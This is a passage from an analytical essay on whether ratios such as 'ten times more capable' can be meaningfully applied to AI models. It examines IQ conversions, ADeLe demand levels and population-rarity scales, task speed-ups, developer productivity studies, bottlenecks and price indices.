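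The argument rightly compares IQs by subtracting them. But the curves' similarity is weak evidence, because item response theory and Epoch's index both assume a logistic link function. Two scales built with this function will show similar curves even if they measure different things.

The conversion from compute to IQ points is also very uncertain. The chance of answering an IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over 25 points for some questions and 70 for others, while benchmark scores make the same rise over 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute therefore corresponds to between about 12 and 140 IQ points, depending on which question we match with which benchmark. The IQ figures are also for single questions, whereas a benchmark mixes questions of different difficulty, which spreads the rise in its score over a wider range of compute.

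At 50 points per order of magnitude, GPT-5 would be 109 IQ points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By comparison, the highest scores that IQ tests can reliably measure are around 145, or 45 points above average. Visitors to Arena preferred GPT-5's answers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by odds of only 1.7 to 1. These votes make a 109-point gap hard to believe, although they don't measure intelligence.

The conversion is even stranger for people. Nearly everyone has an IQ between 55 and 145, and that 90-point range would correspond to a 63-fold difference in effective compute. Human brains differ far less than that in size. For people, effective compute could only mean the compute some AI training recipe would need to match them, and nobody has measured that.

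Researchers could test the conversion by giving the same unpublished IQ questions to people and to a family of models trained with different amounts of compute. If 50 more IQ points and an order of magnitude more training compute raised success equally on nearly every question, that would be some evidence for the conversion. It would still be a guess above the range of human scores, where there are no people to compare the models with.

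### Separating size from capability

The case for linking capability to compute would be stronger if researchers could distinguish a model's skills from its size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to do this by combining latent-factor models, which psychologists use to infer abilities from the correlations between test results, with scaling laws, which AI researchers use to predict performance from size or compute. In an earlier study of 29 language models, Burnell and colleagues used only a latent-factor model and found that the main factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

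In Kearns's combined model, a language model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its test scores. Each test also has its own error term, so an oddly worded test distorts the estimated capabilities less. Kearns fitted the model to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 kinds of reasoning and language problems. Once the model took size into account, the dominant general factor disappeared, which suggests that this factor had mostly reflected size. The new capability estimates also predicted results on left-out tasks better than estimates from the method of Ruan and colleagues, which has no separate error terms.

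This helps explain why a single number based on compute summarises benchmark scores so well. It is also a reason not to call that number intelligence, because models of the same size can have different skills. However, Kearns measures size by the number of parameters, and a model with few parameters can use a lot of training compute if its developers train it on enough data. Kearns also notes that the method cannot show cause and effect.

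A stronger test would replace the number of parameters with training compute and use many families, each with models spanning several orders of magnitude. Researchers could fit the equation to the smaller models and use it to predict how the larger ones do on new tasks. Accurate predictions would support extending the line to GPT-5. The test would also show whether k really differs between families. If it does, there is no single ratio for GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with more data. Otherwise, the range from 67 to 1,100 is mostly estimation error and would shrink with better data.

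## Levels based on how few people can do a task

Effective compute and Epoch's index both depend on other AI models, which change from year to year. The human population changes much more slowly, so some researchers propose describing an AI model's ability by how few people can do the same tasks. On such a scale, one person in a thousand can do a level 3 task, and one in ten thousand can do a level 4 task.

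METR times professionals, and the Atari scores used a single games tester as the human reference. This proposal compares AI with everyone in the world, including small children and people who never went to school.

### Rating what a question demands

The proposal builds on ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 16,108 questions that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues took from 20 existing benchmarks for *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The language model GPT-4o rated every question on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and verbal comprehension, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer it.

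The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A written rubric describes each level and gives three examples. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved without her knowing may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions with the same rubrics and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. People and a language model can therefore apply the rubrics in much the same way, but their agreement does not show that the levels are evenly spaced.

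Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to give each AI model a level for each ability. For each level of an ability, they select the questions that have that level on the ability and no higher level on any other, so that a failure probably reflects a lack of that ability. Then, much as METR does with task length, they fit a falling logistic curve to the model's success rates. The model's level is roughly the point where the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has a level of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

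This level depends much less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its own level, 4.3. Adding other AI models would not change Llama's level either.

The levels of the best models are less certain. No question is rated above 5, and OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of all questions correctly, so some of its curves fall to 50% only above that level. To constrain the curves there, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half the weight in the fit. Their 15 models include neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor GPT-5, so the study gives no ratio for that pair.

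### From school years to shares of the population

Levels for logic and chemistry are comparable only if they share a unit. Zhou and colleagues started with knowledge, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, university and graduate study. They noticed that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, and adopted this as a rule of thumb for all 18 scales. Under their second definition, a random group of 10^l people should have a 95% chance of including someone who succeeds at a level l task.

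Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, turned the idea into a formula. If p is the share of the world's population that succeeds, they summarise ADeLe's original rule as

L = log_B(√B/p) = ½ − log_B(p)

and replace it with

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base, originally 10. The four versions disagree about how rare a level is.

| Definition, with base 10 | People who succeed at level 2 | People who succeed at level 4 |
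|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb from schooling | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 95% chance of a success among 10^l people | 1 in 34 | 1 in 3,300 |
| ½ − log₁₀(p) | 1 in 32 | 1 in 3,200 |
| −log₁₀(p) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

### Is level 4 twice level 2?

Zhou and colleagues say they designed ratio scales, on which a question at level 6 has double the demand of one at level 3. They interpret doubling the level as halving the log-odds of a correct answer. This interpretation cannot be right for the curves they fit. If a model answers 88% of level-1 questions correctly (log-odds of 2), the halving rule implies that it would succeed on 73% at level 2, 62% at level 4 and 56% at level 8. Its success rate would never fall below 50%, so the model could not be assigned a level.

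They also point out that researchers commonly treat ratings with five or more steps as interval or ratio data. This can be convenient in statistics, but it does not make the steps equal or give the ratings a true zero.

Under the newer formula, a task that everyone can do (p = 1) has level L = 0 in every base, and changing the base multiplies all levels by the same factor. A task that 1% of people can do therefore always has twice the level of a task that 10% can do (2 and 1 in base 10, or 6.6 and 3.3 in base 2). Doubling the level squares the success rate. The original rule lacks this property because it adds half a level, so a task that everyone can do has level 0.5. On that rule, level 2 is a success rate of 1 in 32, the square of which is about 1 in 1,000, but level 4 is 1 in 3,200.

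Adding levels on the newer scale also has a natural meaning. The chance that two randomly chosen people both succeed at a level-2 task is 1 in 10,000, the same as the chance that one randomly chosen person succeeds at a level-4 task. In base 2, the level is the number of coin flips in a row that would have to land heads to be equally unlikely. Rarity is therefore a quantity in Michell's sense, because its amounts can be combined.

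Romero and colleagues write that equal steps multiply the odds of success by equal factors. Their formula actually multiplies the probability of success by equal factors, and odds and probability are close only when success is rare.

| One level up, base 10 | Probability divided by | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 9% | 10 | 91 |
| 50% to 5% | 10 | 19 |
| 10% to 1% | 10 | 11 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 10 | 10.1 |

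The difference matters for the ratio claim, because log-odds are zero at a success rate of 50% and not at universal success.

Even a sound ratio scale leaves "ten times more capable" ambiguous. Suppose one model reaches 50% on tasks at level 2 and another reaches 50% on tasks at level 4. The second model's level is twice as high, but only one-hundredth as many people can do tasks at that level. Neither ratio depends on the base of the logarithm, and the formula doesn't determine which one is the ratio of capabilities.

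Zero also has two meanings. Zhou and colleagues use it for a task that makes no demand, while Romero and colleagues use it for a task that everyone can do. A task that nearly everyone can do can still be demanding. Most people recognise a friend's face easily, but engineers needed decades to build machines that could do it.

ADeLe's ratings help predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to do this from the ratings alone. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly about 84% of the time, or 75% on benchmarks it had not seen. But the program was a random forest, which uses only whether a rating is above or below certain thresholds. Relabelling levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000 would leave its predictions unchanged, so its success supports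 the order of the levels but not the spacing between them.

### Estimating how the world would do

Because nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population on these questions, Romero and colleagues collected results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, and the UK Biobank health study. They gave language models each question, the success rate of the people who tried it and a description of those people, and asked what share of the world's population would succeed. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA had solved a problem about walking speed. The language model had to adjust this figure for age, schooling, forgetting, health and much else.

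Since the true success rates for the world's population are unknown, Romero and colleagues checked the method on an easier problem. They gave five language models the success rate of one group, such as older participants or students from one country, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test.

| Test | Mean error of the five language models | Mean error if the group's own rate is left unadjusted |
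|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 |
| TIMSS | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.13 |

An error of 0.03 is 3 percentage points. The language models clearly improved on the unadjusted rates on ICAR, but three of the five did worse than no adjustment on TIMSS. The models' predictions followed the order of difficulty moderately well for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, with a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation was only 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness in a method for estimating the whole world's success rates. Romero and colleagues regard it as a sign that the method needs more cultural context, and expect better models and data to narrow the gap.

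The estimates for the world also depend on which language model makes them. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the students' actual results by an average of 9 percentage points, and the other four models' estimates by 43 to 45. If all five models answered the same questions, DeepSeek's estimates must differ from each other model's by at least 34 points on average.

The same error in percentage points can also produce very different errors in level. An estimate that is 3 points too high lowers the level only from 0.30 to 0.28 if half the population can answer the question, but from 3 to 1.5 if one person in a thousand can. Errors on rare successes may well be smaller than 3 points, but the reported averages do not show whether they are.

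### One level is not one order of magnitude

If ADeLe's rule of thumb were right, success would become ten times as rare with each rated level. Romero and colleagues tested this by calculating the average estimated level of the questions at each rated level and fitting a straight line. If the line has slope m, success becomes 10^m times as rare with each rated level, and 10^m is the fitted base.

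| Ability | Fitted base | How much rarer success becomes over three levels | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000 times | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | 5,100 times | 0.86 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 300 times | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 times | 0.77 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 32 times | 0.98 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 4 times | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 times | 0.67 |

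A step from level 2 to level 5 is therefore more than four orders of magnitude for volume but well under one for comprehension, which has a base of about 1 according to Romero and colleagues. A model at level 4 on both scales is not equally unusual on each. They suggest moving some of the rubric levels and writing harder questions for the scales with low bases. For understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, so questions with higher ratings seem easier, probably because there are so few of them.

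These bases are rough because each line runs through at most five averages, and those averages depend on the language models' estimates. But the bases vary so widely, from 1.3 to 32, that a common base of 10 looks unlikely.

The lines create a further problem for the ratio claim, because they do not pass through zero. For knowledge, the fitted line is

estimated level = 0.71 × rated level + 0.80

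In this calibration, ratings of 2 and 4 become estimated levels of 2.22 and 3.64, a ratio of 1.64 instead of 2. These levels still include the extra half-level. Subtracting it gives 1.72 and 3.14, a ratio of 1.83. Choosing a better base corrects the slope but not the constant. For a question with known human results, we can calculate −log_B(p) directly and compare levels as ratios. Most benchmark questions have only ratings, and the calibration gives no reason to think that ratios of ratings are meaningful.

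### Beyond the reach of human samples

The higher levels are hard to measure even with perfectly random sampling. If none of n randomly chosen people can do a task, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/n. One of the five sources had 189 participants, enough to show that a question lies above level 1.8. The original ICAR sample of 97,000 could reach level 4.5, and the 168,415 people who took UK Biobank's reasoning test could reach 4.7, but none of these three groups was a random sample of the world's population.

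For some skills, we can count the people who have them instead of sampling. About 2,000 people hold the title of chess grandmaster, so playing at grandmaster strength is at about level 6.6. This method works only where someone keeps a register, and it misses people who have the skill but never sought the title.

In base 10, the highest finite level is 9.9, for a task that only one of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people can do. With the fitted bases, it is about 6.6 for volume and 14 for knowledge. If nobody can do a task, p is zero and the level is infinite, so a calculation slightly too long for the best human calculator has the same level as one a million times longer. Romero and colleagues hope to make statements such as "above human level" precise, but human success rates cannot measure how far a task is beyond human ability.

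### Rare skills and difficult ones

The ability to do a task can also be rare for reasons unrelated to difficulty. About 400,000 people speak Icelandic, or one person in 20,000, so understanding an Icelandic bedtime story has a level of 4.3, even though Icelandic five-year-olds can do it. A task's level can change with schooling, too. Reading was once a rare skill, and its level has fallen as more people have learned it, although the task has stayed the same.

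Keeping the 18 scales separate is a partial answer. The bedtime story would require rare knowledge but little reasoning, so a model that understood it would gain credit only for the knowledge. Romero and colleagues also address the concern that people and machines find different things hard. They cite evidence that both fail more often as additions get longer or anagrams get harder, and METR's finding that AI models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. This supports using human difficulty to rank tasks roughly for AI, but it doesn't show that a tenfold drop in the number of people who can do a task is always the same step in capability.

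Romero and colleagues defend basing the scale on the world's population mainly by arguing that every unit starts with a convention. The metre was originally a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Horsepower came from James Watt's comparison of engines with horses, but we can now use it for things unlike horses, such as mills and light bulbs. Similarly, they argue, we could take the average human foot as a unit of length and use it to measure anything, including feet, without being circular. The exact composition of the world's population would matter little once it had been used to fix the scale.

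This is a good reply to the complaint that a human unit is arbitrary or circular. But a horse, like SPEC's reference computer, sets only the size of the unit, so using stronger horses would not have changed the ratios between engines. The human population also determines how far apart the levels are.

We can measure height independently of how rare it is, so we can use it to compare the levels with the quantity itself. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. About one man in 44 is taller than 189 cm, and one in 32,000 is taller than 203 cm. The corresponding levels are 1.6 and 4.5, so the second is 2.7 times the first, although 203 cm is only 7% more than 189 cm. If men varied twice as much in height, the levels would be 0.8 and 1.6, and the ratio would fall to 2.1. The ratio would change even though the two heights stayed the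 same, so changing the population does more than change the unit.

Romero and colleagues mention measuring short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers a person can remember, but they object that such a count cannot be compared with a level of reasoning. Converting both to rarity makes them comparable, but the ratio between two people's memory levels then differs from the ratio between their counts. If half of all people could remember four numbers and one in a thousand could remember eight, the levels would be 0.3 and 3, so a person who remembered twice as many numbers would have ten times the level.

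## Ratios of speed, output and price

Running times, counts of finished jobs and prices all have a true zero, so "ten times" is meaningful for them without the assumptions behind a capability index. But such a ratio describes results in a particular setting, and the AI system is only one cause of those results. For example, running the same model on faster chips may halve the time it takes to answer without making the answers any better.

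### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

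Mythos Preview's code therefore ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. The starting code acts as a reference, like the VAX in SPEC's tests. If it had contained an extra flaw that made it five times slower, and both models had fixed the flaw, the speed-ups would have been 15 for Opus 4 and 260 for Mythos Preview, and the ratio would still be 17. If only Mythos Preview had fixed it, Opus 4's speed-up would have been 3 and the ratio 87. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not show how much faster real training would become. It considers the comparison between models more informative, but that comparison can also depend on the starting code, as the example shows.

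There are several ways to compare the models, even on one piece of code. If the original code took an hour to run, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes and Mythos Preview's would take 69 seconds.

| Quantity | Opus 4 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to the original | 3 | 52 | 17 |
| Number of times the speed doubled | 1.6 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Minutes saved per run | 40 | 58.8 | 1.5 |

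All three quantities have true zeros, so their ratios are meaningful, but none of these is the ratio of the models' programming skill. Someone who pays for computing time may care most about the first or the last. The second may be closer to the amount of programming work, because separate improvements to code often multiply.

### From one task to a company's output

The ratios are smaller for Anthropic's staff. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps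 them. In July, Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied another company from the outside, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a "2×" mandate to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a batch of code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and found an increase whose size depends on the comparison used.

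| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, including months with none | 2.31 |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 |
| Each developer's output, compared with before they used AI | 1.72 |
| The same, without changes that affected all developers in the same month | 1.46 |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a ratio of 2.09. He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate because the raw increase includes changes that affected everyone. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect remains uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average effects after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

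The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number and size of pull requests do not measure how much the added code accomplished.

The result also depends on which input we divide the output by. From July 2025 to April 2026, pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7, while monthly spending on Anthropic's tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per dollar of this spending therefore fell to about a twelfth of their earlier level, although part of the fall probably reflects developers switching from another tool.

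### How bottlenecks shrink the ratio

Software goes through several stages before anyone uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: those that suggest code as the developer types, those that write it under supervision, and those that carry out whole tasks alone.

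| Measure of output | With AI tools, divided by without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Two people could accurately report a 17-fold increase and a 30% increase for the same developers and tools. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The added apps may be of poor quality, or users may need more time to find them.

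Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, explains part of this shrinkage. If a step takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table applies this to the two speed-ups from Anthropic's training-code task.

| Share of the work that becomes faster | Step 3 times faster | Step 52 times faster | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
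| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 14.6 | 20 |

If the step is half of the work, a 17-fold difference between two models on that step becomes a difference of about 1.3 overall.

Amdahl's law assumes that people can spend the time they save on the remaining steps. Demirer and colleagues consider what happens if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

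[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when it receives 1% more work, and ρ measures how easily more incoming work can replace human effort. With ρ = −1, the formula is Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply ρ = −3, which means extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If θ is 0.5, ten times as much code raises the next stage's output by only 26%. If θ is 0.9, output rises by a factor of 2.15, and an unlimited amount of code would add less than 1% more.

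At the company with the "2×" mandate, code review was the bottleneck. The total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company turned to AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The doubling in output thus depended partly on a decision to check less of the code by hand. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure would miss defects nobody had noticed yet.

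### Why the figures cannot be chained

Ratios can be chained only when the denominator of one is the numerator of the next, as in a/b × b/c = a/c. A 52-fold gain on one task can't be combined this way with a twofold gain in pull requests, because the first ratio compares the running times of a program and the second compares the output of a group of people at different times.

The ratios within one study cannot be multiplied together either. Multiplying the gains in lines of code, commits and releases (17.3 × 2.8 × 1.3) would give 63, but this would count the same work three times, because the 30% increase in releases already includes the effect of the extra code.

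We also cannot use one study's bottlenecks to fill in another study's results. In the GitHub data, pull requests rose by a factor of 2.5 and releases by 1.3. If the factor for releases were always 1.3/2.5 times the factor for pull requests, the company with the mandate would have 1.09 times as many releases. But by the same rule, releases would fall by almost half at a company whose pull requests did not change. Assuming instead that releases grow as a constant power of pull requests avoids this problem and gives 1.24. Without data on the company's own releases and bottlenecks, we have no reason to trust either figure.

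### The price of a given capability

Developers usually charge for access to their models by the token. At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. With three input tokens for every output token, the average prices are $6 and $3.44 per million tokens. GPT-5 cost 0.57 times as much per token as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it was the more capable model. A model with a price of zero is free but can still be capable.

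Prices measure progress better if we hold capability fixed. One method tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a certain benchmark score. It needs only an ordinal scale of capability, because we only have to know which models reach the score. "This level of performance became ten times cheaper" can therefore be meaningful even if "ten times more capable" is not. But prices fall at different rates for different levels of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study that found yearly falls ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold.

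Zhu's own index covers the whole range of models instead of only the cheapest at one level. It combines posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. The basic equation is

log p = α + βθ + δ

where p is a model's price per token in a given month, θ is its capability and β is how much the logarithm of the price rises with capability. The last term, δ, has one value for each month and gives the price level at constant capability.

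Like Epoch's scale, the capability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, but neither affects the index. If we replace every θ with kθ + c, the fitted β is divided by k and α shifts by a constant, but the differences between months stay the same.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model much and instead release better models at similar prices. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole fall in the index comes from the rise in estimated capability.

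The price index therefore depends on the spacing of the capability scale. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that some models may have seen in training, the order of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998). But the yearly fall in price shrank from 40% to 29% under the main method, which was within the margin of error, and more clearly under another method, from 59% to 32%. Agreement about the order of models is not enough for a price index of this kind, which needs an interval scale.

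A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use if it needs more of them. If GPT-5 used twice as many tokens on a task as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same mix of input and output tokens, the task would cost 15% more with GPT-5. Zhu therefore also calculated prices per completed task, in three versions that start at different times.

| Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% confidence interval |
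|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The direction of the trend depends on the time period chosen, and none of the results rules out a rise or a fall. One reason is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version.

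### Are economic measures the least bad yardstick?

The best argument for economic measures is that they record things people already care about. A doubling of unemployment would plainly matter, but it is unclear whether anyone should worry if a model reaches 300 on Epoch's index. A customer who pays more for a better model shows that the improvement is worth at least the extra money to them, without having to decide how much more capable the model is. Economic results also depend on parts of a job that benchmarks often omit, such as reviewing and maintaining code. If AI were transforming society, we would expect to see large changes in output, wages or employment.

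Economic effects can lag far behind capability. At the company with the "2×" mandate, developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and their output doubled only after about nine months of use. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models released in the same period. They compare this delay with the one that followed the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised work and trained staff.

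The results also depend on who uses the tools and for what. In the same company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. Other studies that He and colleagues cite found effects ranging from a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers to speed-ups of 21% to 56% on isolated tasks. If people use the time they save to make their work more pleasant, their output may not rise.

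Prices also depend on competitors. If a rival offers an equally good model at a tenth of the price, customers will pay less for the original, although its answers have not changed. Zhu's estimates show that a fixed difference on the capability scale does not correspond to a fixed ratio of prices. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the 13 months to February 2025, but only 1.9 times as much in the 13 months to July 2026. Without the six suspect benchmarks, the ratio instead rises from 1.3 to 1.6.

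Finally, economic measures record value rather than ability. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not have happened without AI, so the company presumably valued them at less than four years of an engineer's salary. A small gain in reliability can also produce a large gain in value, if it makes a model useful for a whole class of jobs.

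These objections are serious if we want to know how capable a model is, but less so if we want to know how AI is affecting jobs or prices, because delays and bottlenecks help determine those effects. Economic measures may come too late to warn of danger, because a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous before anyone has made or lost money through it.
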